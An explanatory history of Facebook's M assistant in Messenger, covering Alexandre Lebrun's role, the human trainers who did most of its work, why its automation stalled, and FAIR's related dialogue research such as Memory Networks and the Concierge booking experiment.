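# Alexandre Lebrun at Facebook: the M assistant and AI research in Paris

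## What was Facebook M, and what did Lebrun do on it?

M was a personal assistant that Facebook tested inside Messenger from August 2015 to January 2018. Users typed requests in ordinary language, such as for a restaurant table or for help in an argument with a cable company, and software and paid staff handled them together. Alexandre Lebrun, a French entrepreneur who joined Facebook when it bought his language start-up Wit.ai, led the team that built M. He later worked at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) under its founder, Yann LeCun, and now runs AMI Labs, which the two men started together.

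Lebrun had worked on conversational software for more than a decade before he joined Facebook. He holds degrees from École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris, according to the start-up network Aleph, and in 2002 he founded VirtuOz, which made automated customer-service agents for businesses. The speech-recognition company Nuance bought VirtuOz in January 2013, according to the analyst firm Opus Research (Aleph gives 2012). After a short time at Nuance, Lebrun started Wit.ai with Willy Blandin and Laurent Landowski, whom the French education ministry's site Éduscol also lists as founders of VirtuOz. Speech Technology magazine's *The 2016 Speech Industry Luminaries* (2016) dates the start of Wit.ai to early 2014. The founders' announcement of the sale, quoted in Business Insider's *Facebook Acquires An 18-Month-Old Speech Recognition Startup, Wit.ai* in January 2015, is the more reliable source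 and puts the start 18 months before the announcement, in mid-2013.

Wit.ai gave outside developers a ready-made way to turn a sentence into something a program could act on. Such software usually identifies the intent, meaning what the person wants done, and the details needed to do it. A restaurant booking program, for example, needs a place, a time and a party size, and it keeps asking until it has all three, a method engineers call slot filling. Lebrun told Opus Research that he kept the service free to collect as many queries as possible, because the software's understanding improved with their volume. When Facebook announced the purchase on 5 January 2015, Wit.ai had about 6,000 developers and Facebook had 1.35 billion active users. The press mostly saw the purchase as a deal for voice technology. Snyder (2015), in *Is Facebook channeling the power of Siri?*, imagined people dictating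 their status updates.

M came out eight months later and worked by text. The Wit.ai team had joined Messenger under David Marcus, a former PayPal president who had run Facebook's messaging business since 2014. Marcus credited Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, with the idea for M. The project leaked in July under the code name Moneypenny, and Marcus announced M on 26 August in a post that SiliconANGLE's *Facebook reveals details about its human-powered virtual assistant ‘M’* (2015) quoted the same day.

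Marcus and Lebrun gave M no fixed list of tasks, so users could ask it for anything. This kind of conversation, called open-ended dialogue, set M apart from Apple's Siri and the other assistants of the time, which mostly operated a phone's functions. The two men's reasons differed somewhat. Marcus said that autumn that Facebook wanted to find out what people would ask for and how long each task took, and could decide afterwards what to keep. Lebrun thought the value lay in the odd requests. In August 2015 he told Popular Science, for its article *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*, that M should do what a user asked "even if it's a little bit specific or weird". His team had in mind requests such as travel with an infant or on an airline's blackout dates.

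Early users gave M a wide range of tasks. A Facebook employee had it schedule a string of home visits from moving companies. One reporter got it to book a flight, lower a cable bill and write a song. Luckerson (2015), in *Here’s how Facebook’s new digital assistant works in the real world*, called M "a kind of concierge service". At first, Facebook ruled out little besides requests for tobacco, alcohol, guns and escorts. But slot filling depends on knowing in advance which details a task requires, so it could not handle requests that nobody had foreseen. Facebook hired people to handle those.

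### How M handled a request

Facebook's managers liked to use the example of ordering flowers. The user typed the request into Messenger. Software built on Wit.ai's platform worked out what the user wanted and drafted one or more replies, such as a question about the budget. A trainer, one of the contractors who worked on M at Facebook's headquarters in California, read the drafts and either sent one or wrote a different reply. The conversation continued until the trainer had the details needed for the order. A user with a credit card on file could then approve the purchase with a couple of taps.

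"Everything the trainers do, we record every step," Lebrun told Wired in August 2015, a remark that Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* quoted two months later. If a trainer approved a draft reply, Facebook logged it as a good example, and if the trainer replaced it, Facebook logged it next to the better reply, as BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* explained when the project ended. Each conversation therefore produced labelled training data, which was as much the purpose of the arrangement as serving customers.

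The amount of work a trainer had to do varied widely between requests. Cade Metz, who interviewed Lebrun for the Wired report, gave two examples. If a user asked for a joke, the software could fetch one from an online joke service, but if a user wanted an appointment for a driving test, a trainer had to phone to arrange it. The joke is easy to automate because a program can take the user's message, query a known service and return the text. For the driving test, the log might show that a trainer called an office and got a date, but most of the skill was in the phone conversation. Lebrun told Popular Science he hoped that in three years M would be able to call the cable company or the motor-vehicle office and wait on hold.

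At launch, Facebook had "a few dozen" trainers, according to a spokesperson quoted in Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*. They served a few hundred users, all in the San Francisco area, so there was roughly one trainer for every ten users. Marcus expected to employ thousands of trainers eventually. Messenger then had 700 million users, so even thousands of trainers would have been enough only if the software handled nearly everything.

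The trainer's job was new, and Facebook was still defining it. The company looked for people with a background in customer service, not researchers or engineers. Most of the trainers had college degrees. They checked quality, taught the software, did research and made calls for users, and kept M running around the clock. They must have done almost all of M's work at first. Marcus recalled in July 2016 that the software initially could not even report the weather in Bordeaux (01net, *Facebook wants more bots in Messenger*, 2016).

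Quartz pointed out that the trainers were producing data that might replace them. Lebrun said that the trainers did not complain when the software got something right, since it left them with less work, and that Facebook would need trainers for years. Marcus went further and said in November 2015 that no version of the service would run without people. Popular Science had got the opposite impression from Facebook in August, that the company hoped eventually to need no humans.

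### From small models to deep learning

The spokesperson who gave Business Insider the number of trainers also attributed the technology in M to FAIR. At launch, however, FAIR's technology was mostly planned for M rather than already in it. Popular Science reported that M ran entirely on Wit.ai's platform, most of which was built before Facebook bought the company. The methods that Metz named in Wired, conditional random fields and maximum entropy classifiers, were standard in language processing well before the deep-learning boom. Systems of that period usually used the classifier to identify what the user wanted and the conditional random field to pick out details such as dates and places, a task called slot filling. M's software probably did the same.

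A maximum entropy classifier sorts a whole message into one of several categories, such as "book a restaurant" or "send flowers". Engineers choose a set of clues, for example whether the word "table" occurs, and the program learns from past examples how strongly each clue counts for or against each category. For a new message it adds up the weights of the clues it finds and converts the totals into probabilities:

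P(category | message) = exp(total for that category) ÷ sum of exp(total) over all categories

The name refers to the rule for setting the weights. The probabilities must match how often clues and categories occur together in the examples and otherwise be as even as possible, which avoids assumptions the examples don't support.

A conditional random field uses the same arithmetic on a sequence. It labels every word in the message and scores the labels together, so each word's label affects the labels of its neighbours. In "a table for four at eight on Friday", "four" and "eight" are both numbers, but the surrounding words and their labels mark the first as a party size and the second as a time. Once the program has labelled the sentence, it can fill the slots.

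Both methods need only a few thousand examples to produce a useful model, because engineers have already decided what kinds of clue to look for. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, leaves the network to find the useful patterns itself, so it generally needs far more data.

The plan Lebrun described to Wired followed from this difference. His team would start by training a model on a few thousand examples of a task, enough for it to draft replies. With trainers correcting the drafts, the team could gather about a million examples, then go to LeCun's group and use deep learning. Marcus described the same process in November 2015. He said Facebook would take one kind of task at a time, estimate whether it needed another 10,000, 50,000 or a million requests, and then decide whether it was worth the trouble.

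The plan was sensible, and it continued what Lebrun had done at Wit.ai, where he gave the service away to get the queries. But the test was too small for it. To produce a million examples, 500 users would each have to supply 2,000, all for a single kind of task if every task needed its own million. The plan assumed that M would grow quickly or that most tasks would need far fewer examples.

FAIR's work reached M sooner than a strict reading of the plan would suggest. In late 2015, Facebook announced in *Teaching machines to see and understand* that it had added a Memory Network, a neural network that stores earlier utterances and reads them back to choose a reply, to M. The example it gave was modest. When someone wanted flowers, the software now began by asking "What's your budget?" and "Where are you sending them?" A slot-filling program would ask the same questions, but the network had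 learned them from examples, without an engineer writing them. Lebrun was happy for FAIR to use M in this way, calling it "really risk-free" since a trainer would catch the mistakes.

### Who was answering

That assurance holds only if a trainer saw every reply before the user did, and reports conflict on whether this happened. Marcus said in November 2015 that the software always drafted first and trainers then reviewed the drafts. Even for flowers, where the drafts had become good within about six weeks, a trainer still had to validate them. Facebook described the process the same way in a post from the same season. However, Big Medium's *Facebook’s Perfect, Impossible Chatbot* summarised a different account, given by Tom Simonite of MIT Technology Review in 2017, in which the algorithms tried to work out what the user wanted and a person took over only when they failed. By that account,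 some replies reached users without a trainer having read them.

Most likely, trainers checked everything in 2015 and did less on some tasks by 2017, and some of the apparent change comes from reporters' shorthand. The evidence that Facebook loosened the checks as the software improved is weaker than the dates of the reports suggest. Popular Science wrote in August 2015 that trainers took over "if there's a request that M doesn't understand", although by Marcus's account they were reading everything at that time. Looking back in January 2018, BuzzFeed News wrote that a contractor reviewed each reply. Flower orders, the task with the most progress, never became fully automatic. Best Practice AI, which compiles business uses of AI, describes a later stage at which the software fetched quotes from online florists by itself and a person chose which ones the user would see.

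Users knew that people were involved. Marcus's launch announcement described M as artificial intelligence "trained and supervised by people", and anyone who asked M what it was got a stock answer: "I'm AI, but humans train me." But users could not tell whether the AI or a trainer had written a given message, because trainers took over without notice and answered under the same name. Reporters looked for signs, and Quartz thought that the delays before some of the better answers showed that humans had written them.

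The stock answer was accurate for replies that the software drafted and a trainer approved, but much less accurate for some of the feats that made M famous among its testers. When one reporter had M draw a picture of his brother, Lebrun said afterwards that a trainer had drawn it, because nobody had made such a request before and the software couldn't handle it. "Train" is a strange word for drawing a picture on the software's behalf. Marcus nonetheless said he "fiercely" rejected the charge that M was a person pretending to be a machine. *Facebook's digital assistant blends AI with customer service staff* (2015), an outside academic's article in The Conversation, described M more accurately as "a curious mix of machine learning, automation, and human comprehension".

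### Lebrun's position in 2016

In April 2016 Facebook opened Messenger to chat bots, small programs through which a business can talk to its customers, and released a bot engine for building them. Stan Chudnovsky, Messenger's head of product, told Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Facebook Messenger’s Product Chief Talks About His Love Of Chat Bots*, that Lebrun's Wit.ai team had built both the engine and M, and that the engine offered outside developers much of what had worked in M. He imagined M one day bringing a suitable bot into a conversation and letting it take over, though Facebook had not yet decided how M and the bots would work together.

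According to Speech Technology's profile of that year, Lebrun played a large part in both products and headed the dozens of contractors who validated M's answers, so he was in charge of the trainers as well as the engineers. He still headed Wit.ai, which continued to serve outside developers from within Facebook and by then had more than 45,000 of them. The profile was part of a trade magazine's list of luminaries, so it is a favorable source, but Marcus confirmed the main point in July, when he told 01net that Lebrun led M in partnership with LeCun.

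Sources therefore describe Lebrun as M's leader from August 2015 to at least July 2016. In a 2017 article about M, Simonite quoted Landowski, Lebrun's co-founder at Wit.ai, as M's leader.

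## Why was most of M's work never automated?

By April 2017, Landowski could not say when software would take over from M's trainers. In an interview with Simonite, quoted by Big Medium, he said the team sometimes guessed three years, or five, "but maybe it's 10 years or more". Lebrun also admitted that year that automation had grown more slowly than hoped. On 8 January 2018, Facebook told the testers that the service would end on 19 January.

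Facebook said that M had served its purpose. The company had started the project to learn "what people needed and expected of an assistant", according to the statement printed in CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant*, and would use the results in its other AI work. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) reported that a spokesperson declined to give a more specific reason, the number of trainers or the cost. The official reason is true but incomplete. Marcus had said in 2015 that Facebook wanted to find out what people would ask for, but the company also wanted a product. He told BuzzFeed News that November that M had a good chance of scaling, "otherwise we wouldn't be doing it".

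Facebook offered the trainers other jobs at the company, which was then adding 4,000 content moderators to its existing 3,500. It kept one part of M in Messenger, M suggestions, which it had released to all its US users in April 2017. Opus Research listed six functions at the release: suggesting stickers, making payments, sharing a location, coordinating plans, starting a poll and hailing a ride. The feature looked for keywords in a conversation. A mention of dinner might bring up a delivery company's bot, and a mention of a recipe might bring up the Food Network's, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook will kill its M personal assistant on January 19* (2018).

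M suggestions made some silly mistakes. When a CNNMoney reporter and a friend discussed a novel with "exsanguinated corpses" in it, the feature proposed that they make dinner plans. But a bad suggestion does the user almost no harm, and the steps for hailing a ride hardly vary, so Facebook could run the feature without trainers. M itself spent people's money and made calls on their behalf, so a mistake could mean booking the wrong flight.

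### How many users, and how much automation?

Most reports of the closure give M about 2,000 users, but they are not all independent. Social Media Today took the figure from The Verge, and Quartz's *Facebook is shuttering M* probably did too, since it cites The Verge on other points. Business Insider's *Facebook is killing off M* had its own unnamed source, who said that M never reached more than "a couple thousand" people. VentureBeat wrote only that the testers numbered in the thousands and included some Facebook employees. A figure of 10,000 for April 2017 also circulates, but 2,000 has better support. The higher figure might count everyone Facebook had invited, though that is a guess.

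The best-known number about M is less well supported than either of these. After the closure, Wired reported an estimate that M's automation rate, the share of its work done without a person, had never passed 30%, but the estimate came from one unnamed source. It is much more certain that people did most of the work. Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, said on the record while M was running, "It's primarily powered by people," in an interview that Gizmodo's *Facebook’s ‘M’ Messenger assistant was mostly just humans behind a keyboard* later quoted. The software's exact share is uncertain and could have been 20% or 40%.

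It is also unclear what the 30% would be a share of. In 2015 Facebook confirmed that people monitored every exchange "from start to finish", as Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant 'M' isn't actually a robot* reported. If monitoring counts as work, the automation rate was zero then. Wired's source may have meant the share of replies that trainers sent unchanged, or the share of requests that M completed without a trainer stepping in, which can be very different. For example, if a flower order takes ten messages, and the trainer approves eight drafts unchanged, rewrites two and then phones the florist, the automation rate is 80% by messages but zero by completed requests.

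In February 2017 the press reported that bots on Messenger failed on 70% of requests. That figure covers the programs that businesses ran on Messenger for their own customers, not M, so it is not the remainder of Wired's 30%. The two add up to 100% by coincidence or because both are rough.

### Requests without a limit

M's automation rate was bound to rise slowly because users could ask for anything. The rate is a sum over every kind of request:

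automation rate = sum of (that kind's share of all requests × the share of it that the software completes alone)

Suppose flower orders are 2% of all requests and the software learns to complete nine in ten of them. The automation rate then rises by 1.8 percentage points. To reach 90%, the team would need the same success with a total of 50 kinds of request, each as common as flower orders and each with its own training examples. Many of M's requests were rare. One tester had M send parrots to a rival news organization. A trainer can work out how to do that in an afternoon, but a program that needs thousands of examples learns little from one.

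M's successes made the problem worse. Wired reported that when M managed a task, users went on to ask for harder ones, so the automation rate could stay flat, or even fall, while the software improved. For example, if the software completes 30 of every 100 requests, and satisfied users then add 20 harder ones that only a trainer can do, the rate drops from 30% to 25% although the software is no worse.

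Because users couldn't see the trainers, they were probably more likely to ask for things the software couldn't do. People who use an ordinary voice assistant soon learn what it can't do and stop asking for it. M's users couldn't learn the software's limits because they saw an assistant that could do nearly everything.

A university project of the same years ran into similar trouble with far fewer resources. Huang (2019), in *On Automating Conversations*, looked back on Chorus, a system in which online workers and software together held open-ended conversations with more than 420 people between 2016 and 2018. *Evorus* (2018) introduced a later framework for the system that automated the work in small steps. Outside developers' chatbots could propose replies alongside the workers' own, the system reused replies from old conversations, and it gradually learned to do some of the voting on which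 reply to send. It was automated gradually because a program meant to replace the workers outright is useless until it can do the whole job. For that reason, the paper argued, the move from human workers to automation had been "limited in practice".

M does not quite fit that diagnosis, because Facebook was already automating gradually. M's drafts saved trainers some typing long before the software could finish a task. But gradual automation still leaves the hard cases for last, and Huang, after two years of running Chorus, treated conversations that were harder to automate as a separate challenge.

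Chorus users averaged about five conversations each over the two years, which also gives a rough idea of how much data a small test produces. At that rate, even 10,000 M users would have produced some 52,000 conversations across all kinds of requests, while Lebrun's plan called for about a million examples of a single kind. M's users probably came back more often, since M could buy things and make phone calls, but reaching a million examples would have taken far more use.

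Letting more people use M would have produced more data, but it would also have made more work for the trainers, who were too expensive for Facebook to expand the test. The small test gave the software too few examples to learn to take over the trainers' work. I think this cycle, more than any single weakness in the software, kept M from being automated.

### Lebrun's arithmetic

Lebrun had seen the staffing problem coming. In 2015 he expected the number of trainers to grow linearly while the number of users grew exponentially. That is possible only if the trainers' share of the work keeps shrinking:

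human work = users × requests per user × human share

If Wired's source was right, M's software automated at most 30% of requests, leaving trainers to handle at least 70%. If each person makes the same number of requests and each request takes a trainer the same time, then every doubling of users requires either twice as many trainers or half the human share. Halving that share just once, from 70% to 35%, would have required automating 65% of requests, more than twice the highest rate the source reported.

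Messenger had 1.2 billion users by April 2017, 120,000 times as many as M's 10,000. To serve them all with the same staff, Facebook would have had to cut the share of requests that needed a human from 70% to about 0.0006%, or one in 170,000. If M had only 2,000 users to begin with, the share would have had to fall to one in 860,000.

Hiring more trainers would have helped less than one might expect. A hundred times the original few dozen, roughly the "thousands" that Marcus expected, could have handled only about 0.06% of requests, or one in 1,700. Even if software had handled 99% of the work, an astonishing result for 2017, Facebook would still have needed some 1,700 times as many trainers as before, or about 60,000 people if it had started with three dozen.

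To serve a million people at its existing automation rate, M would have needed a hundred times the staff. Facebook would then have been paying several thousand people to serve less than a thousandth of Messenger's users. A company that charged each customer might have accepted that, but Facebook's business was offering free products to everyone. An academic writing about M in The Conversation in 2015 had already recognized that it could grow only if the software took work off the staff.

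### Other explanations

Some observers looked for the cause outside the software. BuzzFeed News pointed to Facebook's other troubles by 2018, including fake news, violent content and a Russian influence campaign, which left less room for ambitious experiments. In ITPro's *Facebook ditches its AI virtual assistant*, Carwyn Edwards, a software engineer at Bangor University, guessed from outside the company that Facebook had moved the AI team to policy enforcement or was planning a partnership with another maker of assistants. Changed priorities may well explain why Facebook closed M in January 2018 rather than a year later, but not why people were still doing most of the work after two years.

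Messenger's commercial strategy had also changed. In The Information's *How Messenger and “M” Are Shifting Gears*, Weinberg reported that Facebook had tried for two years to get people to shop through Messenger, with little success, and then began looking for ways to put buttons into conversations between friends. A button might let them book a table as soon as they talked about dinner. Weinberg also reported that M and the bots had struggled to fulfill requests without human help. Facebook turned to buttons after this difficulty, as a way around it.

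Weak demand is a more serious possibility. Casey Newton of The Verge told Zuckerberg that he had found only limited use for M, and Zuckerberg agreed that other users had the same experience, according to Social Media Today. Wired described users asking for ever harder things, but both accounts can be true, since people may test an assistant with extravagant requests for a few weeks and then find that they rarely need a flight booked or a bill disputed. Light use would have made M cheaper to run per person, but it would also have given Facebook less data and less reason to keep paying.

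M's use of text rather than voice explains very little about why most of its work was never automated. By 2018 its competitors were mostly voice assistants, and Facebook was reportedly planning a smart speaker. But a voice assistant has to turn speech into text before working out what the speaker wants, so with voice M would have faced the same task plus an extra step. Voice might have helped only indirectly, if people had spoken short commands instead of typing complicated requests.

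Dennis Mortensen, whose start-up x.ai made software that scheduled meetings by email, raised a different objection in 2015, arguing that working beside people can slow the software's progress. Because M had trainers in reserve, its team never had to turn a request away and had little reason to pick a few tasks and finish automating them. The trainers also solved problems in ways that software of the time could not copy, such as by making phone calls. M suggestions, which had no trainers, did six things and reached every Messenger user in the United States. Removing the trainers from M would have produced a narrower assistant sooner, roughly like the one Facebook ended up with, but the software still could not have argued with a cable company.

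### M's requests today

Landowski's longest guess, ten years, ends in April 2027 and has proved a better forecast than three years or five. The method he and Lebrun were using did not automate most of M's work. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, removed the need to collect separate examples for every kind of task. One model can now attempt a request that nobody foresaw, which M's software could not do. Software now routinely does some of the tasks that once required a trainer, including drawing a picture to order.

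A system can attempt a request without completing it. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published on 9 November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 run at high effort. These scores aren't directly comparable with M's 30%, because freelance projects are mostly harder than M's errands but don't involve keeping a florist on the phone or spending a stranger's money. Still, the rise undermines any reading of M's failure as proof that software can't do broad, loosely specified work. The evidence from M supports only the narrower claim that the methods of 2015 to 2017 couldn't do such work with the data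 a few thousand users could supply.

Staffing every conversation is still a problem, but companies now avoid it by offering the public assistants without trainers. Users check the results themselves and put up with the failures. This works well for a draft letter, which the user can read before sending, but less well for a booking. If an agent gets one trip in ten wrong, the user may not find out until they reach the airport. Facebook had promised to complete users' errands, so it paid trainers to catch such mistakes.

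Forecasts in this area are still unreliable, both at Meta (formerly Facebook) and elsewhere. In July 2026 Zuckerberg told employees that the development of AI agents "has not accelerated in the way we expected" over the previous four months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta’s agentic AI efforts aren’t progressing as fast* (2026). He was talking about the pace of progress and gave no success rate for errands like M's. Lebrun had made a similar admission about M nine years earlier.

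## What did FAIR learn from M, and what was Lebrun's role in Paris?

Facebook also wanted M's conversations for research. When M launched, Popular Science reported that FAIR would use the data M gathered from its users. The most detailed published result that probably drew on M is an experiment in booking restaurants. In *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2016), the FAIR researchers Bordes, Boureau and Weston tested how well several programs could learn to make bookings from past conversations alone, without hand-written rules. Such programs are called end-to-end dialogue systems. The researchers tested them first on simulated conversations and then on about 4,000 real chats from an online concierge service, whose human operators booked restaurants for users by text.

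Bordes and colleagues do not name the service, but the evidence strongly suggests it was M. They thank Lebrun, Landowski and Martin Raison, an engineer from Wit.ai, for help with the data. A user in one of their sample chats opens with "hey concierge", and Lebrun later described M in *From Zuck's office to personalized healthcare* as a "hybrid human+AI concierge service" and called its trainers "concierges". Lebrun, Bottou and Baroni (2017) also wrote in *The long game towards understanding dialog* that collaborating with M had let FAIR test its dialogue tools in real production conditions, and they listed the tasks from Bordes and colleagues' paper among those tools.

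The service in the paper doesn't match M exactly. M took requests of every kind, while the paper describes a service for restaurants. Marcus said that M's software drafted every reply, but the paper mentions only human operators. The researchers may have picked out M's restaurant chats and ignored the drafts. If the service was not M, it is hard to explain why Lebrun and two of his colleagues were helping with its data.

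### How a Memory Network picks a reply

The researchers stripped names, places, dates and phone numbers from the chats and called the dataset Concierge. They then collected every message the operators had sent into a list of 11,482 candidate replies. At each turn, a program ranked the whole list rather than composing a reply, and the researchers checked where the operator's actual reply ranked.

The best program was a Memory Network, the kind of network Facebook had added to M in late 2015. It uses a learned table of word values to turn each message so far into a list of 128 numbers, ignoring word order but marking who wrote the message and when. It turns the user's latest message into the same kind of list, to serve as the query. The network compares the query with each stored message by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. It then converts these totals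 into weights that add up to 1, using the same formula as a maximum entropy classifier.

The network takes a weighted average of the stored messages, passes the result through a second learned table and adds it to the query. The query now combines the user's last message with relevant parts of the conversation, and the network can repeat the step to look for more. It then ranks every candidate reply by comparing it with the query. Training adjusts the tables to make the operators' real replies more probable.

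In one chat, a user wanted a table for brunch, the operator wrote that the restaurant was full, and the user asked about the earliest availability. On the second of two passes through the stored messages, the network put 41% of the weight on the most relevant one, the operator's message that the restaurant was full. It ranked "i'm on it" as the best reply and the operator's actual reply, "i'll check", fourth, though any of its top five would have worked. To allow for such cases, the researchers counted a Concierge prediction as correct if the operator's actual reply ranked in the top ten.

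Even by that generous standard, the network was right only 16.7% of the time. It got every reply right in 1.2% of conversations, about five of the 402 in the test. It had still learned a good deal, since random guessing would have put the right reply in the top ten less than 0.1% of the time.

The data partly explain the low score. They showed that an operator had consulted Yelp or OpenTable but not what the operator found there, so no program could have determined that a restaurant was full. There were also only 3,249 conversations to learn from, far fewer than the million examples in Lebrun's plan, so the experiment could not show what that plan would have achieved at full size.

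A network that is usually wrong can still save work if its probabilities show when it is likely to be right. *OK Facebook*, a January 2017 Ars Technica article, described M as working this way, answering by itself when it estimated its accuracy as high and otherwise asking a trainer. The article's wording is unclear in places, but it supports the view that trainers no longer checked every reply by then.

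### Why good replies could still make a failed booking

A single wrong reply can ruin a booking. Bordes and colleagues therefore reported both per-response accuracy, the share of single replies a system gets right, and per-dialogue accuracy, the share of whole conversations in which every reply is right. If errors occur independently, the two are related by a simple formula:

per-dialogue accuracy = (per-response accuracy)^(number of replies)

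On full simulated bookings, the Memory Network got 96.1% of replies right, and a booking took 18 replies on average. Since 0.961 to the 18th power is 0.49, about 49% of conversations should be free of errors. The researchers found 49.4%. A program would need to get 99.4% of replies right to complete nine bookings in ten without an error.

The formula is less reliable than this close match suggests, because errors tend to cluster. A second version of the network got 93.4% of replies right, which predicts that it would get 29% of conversations entirely right, but it got 19.7%. On Concierge, with about four replies per chat, the formula predicts less than 0.1% and the network got 1.2%, presumably because some chats were easy throughout. But if M's software had been as good as the network was in the simulation, a trainer would still have had to step in on about half of all bookings.

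Hand-written rules scored 100% on the simulated conversations because the simulator was itself a set of rules. It built the users' messages from 43 sentence patterns, and its bot always asked for missing details in the same order, so a programmer could write rules to match. Bordes and colleagues knew that rules would solve these tasks, and included them to find out where learning failed.

Real users were much harder to write rules for. The researchers wrote 28 rules for conversations between real people and an automated booking system, taken from a public research competition. The rules got a third of the replies right but never a whole conversation. The Memory Network did somewhat better on single replies but didn't get a whole conversation right either. This was partly because the booking system misheard people and behaved inconsistently, which made its replies hard to predict by any method.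 The researchers did not try to write rules for Concierge, where users asked for an even wider range of things.

The table gives per-response accuracy, with per-dialogue accuracy in parentheses. The nearest-neighbour method copies the reply that followed the most similar message in the training data.

| Test | Hand-written rules | Nearest neighbour | Memory Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulated bookings | 100% (100%) | 57.1% (0%) | 96.1% (49.4%) |
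| Real users of an automated system | 33.3% (0%) | 21.9% (0%) | 41.1% (0%) |
| Concierge, top ten | not tried | 13.4% (0.5%) | 16.7% (1.2%) |

Bordes and colleagues concluded that simulated conversations were a useful substitute for real ones, because the learning methods ranked in the same order on both. This mattered to FAIR, which could publish a simulator but kept the Concierge chats private. The evidence for this conclusion is rather thin, since the leading methods were only a few points apart on Concierge and the test had about 1,600 replies. Even if the ranking does carry over, a developer who saw only the network's 96.1% on simulated conversations would have badly overestimated how well it would do with M's users.

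One improvement also depended on the simulation. The network tended to confuse phone numbers and addresses because it represented them with similar lists of numbers. In one test it gave a user the address of the wrong restaurant. The researchers added labels that marked which words in a candidate reply matched a known phone number, address or other fact, and accuracy on such questions rose from 59.5% to 100%. The labels required a complete database of restaurants, which Concierge didn't have. For many of M's requests, such as a dispute over a cable bill, no such database could have existed.

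### FAIR's plan in April 2017

Lebrun wrote the 2017 article with Léon Bottou, who had led FAIR's research on language, and Marco Baroni, also a FAIR researcher. They admitted that most dialogue systems were still scripted. Machine learning might work out what a user meant, but if/then rules generally decided what the program did or said. They said FAIR would approach the problem "from both ends", through basic research on machines that learn by communicating, such as the CommAI project, and through lessons from chatbots already in use, such as M.

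In *CommAI*, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) proposed a test far removed from booking restaurants. A program receives and sends one bit at a time, and has to learn everything else, including how bits form letters. A typical task describes a pattern, such as "AB or CD", and asks whether the string "ABAB" fits it. The program gets feedback in simple English, with fewer rewards as it improves. The researchers wanted to measure how quickly a program learns new tasks by reusing what it learned from earlier ones, and they expected existing methods to fail without an enormous number of examples.

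M's software had the same weakness. A program that met CommAI's requirements might have learned to send parrots after seeing a trainer do it once. There is no sign that M's problems inspired the project, though. Baroni and colleagues derived their requirements from general ideas about what a useful AI would need.

The article also listed seven FAIR papers for a conference that month, including two on systems that learn from live conversation. In one of these, *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), a Memory Network answered questions about films and learned from people's reactions. It could learn by imitating its own rewarded answers or by predicting what the teacher would say next. The second method needs no rewards. If the network answers a question about the cast of *Licence to Kill* wrongly and the teacher replies that the answer is Timothy Dalton,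 the network has to learn the right answer to predict that reply.

The researchers first trained the network on 1,000 questions with known answers. They then hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to comment on its answers to 10,000 more. With the first 1,000 questions alone, the network got 33.3% of a separate set of test questions right. Rewarding every correct answer among the 10,000 raised this to 37.5%. Using both rewards and written comments raised it to 44.1%, while using the comments without rewards raised it to 43.1%.

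This could have mattered a great deal to M, because the trainers' corrections were excellent training data but expensive, while users' complaints and corrections were free. But Li and colleagues tested single questions about films, not errands, and their paid teachers had the correct answers in front of them. Learning from comments alone was also unstable. In one simulated test, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to 30% between rounds because it had made so few mistakes that it received too few negative comments to learn from. Combining comments with rewards largely prevented this.

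The 2017 article gives no results from M itself, and other researchers learned little else from inside the project. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey of the field, bases its description of how M worked on "external stories."

### Lebrun's job at FAIR

The article is also the earliest dated evidence that Lebrun worked at FAIR. He was still leading M in July 2016, but by April 2017 he was writing about FAIR's research as "we", so he probably moved in between. The Org's *Alexandre Lebrun*, a short online biography, gives September 2018 as his departure date. If these dates are right, he spent about 17 to 26 months at FAIR.

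Several biographies give him a longer time at FAIR. Aleph credits him with four years there as Head of Engineering. The Org dates his start to January 2015, the month Facebook bought Wit.ai, and French Tech Journal's *Alexandre LeBrun* gives 2015 to 2018. These biographies appear to count all his time at Facebook, including his work on M. Lebrun's own account instead describes three years of research on M after March 2015 and doesn't mention a post at FAIR. He may have continued working on M after he moved.

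His exact title is uncertain too. The *Team* page of Nabla, the medical company he founded next, gives it as "Head of Engineering" at Facebook AI Research, while French Tech Journal gives "Director of Engineering". The best outside evidence is *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), a study by the consultancy Asterès that Meta paid for. It states that a former "Research Engineer Manager of FAIR Paris" co-founded Nabla in 2018, without naming the person. Raison also went from FAIR to co-found Nabla, but Nabla lists him as an engineer, so the manager was almost certainly Lebrun. This title suggests a smaller job than the other two, managing engineers in one office. The study isn't fully independent evidence, because Asterès took its data mainly from LinkedIn, where people write their own profiles.

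Lebrun did not run the Paris laboratory. Its manager was Antoine Bordes, the first author of the Concierge paper, according to XPRIZE. The office opened with about five people in June 2015. It had grown to about 30 researchers by January 2018, when Facebook announced that it would double that number, according to Quartz.

Little is recorded about what Lebrun did there. FAIR employed research engineers alongside its scientists, so he presumably managed people who built software for experiments, but that is a guess from his job title. He is not an author of any of the seven papers in the 2017 article.

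There is just as little information about Lebrun's work with LeCun, with only brief descriptions apart from Marcus's remark about their partnership on M. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* calls Lebrun a former colleague who worked under LeCun. Aleph describes the two as working "alongside" each other, but LeCun was based mainly in New York, where he also taught. LeCun stopped leading FAIR in January 2018, some months before Lebrun left. LeCun later became an adviser to Nabla and then started AMI Labs with Lebrun, which is better evidence that they knew and trusted each other.

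### LeCun on M and prediction

In early 2017, LeCun described his hopes for M to *OK Facebook*, saying that the conversational assistant of the future was "basically M, but completely automated and personalized". It would know its user, go everywhere with them and help with everything. He thought this essentially required human-level intelligence, and he could not say when it would arrive, or whether it would be during his career.

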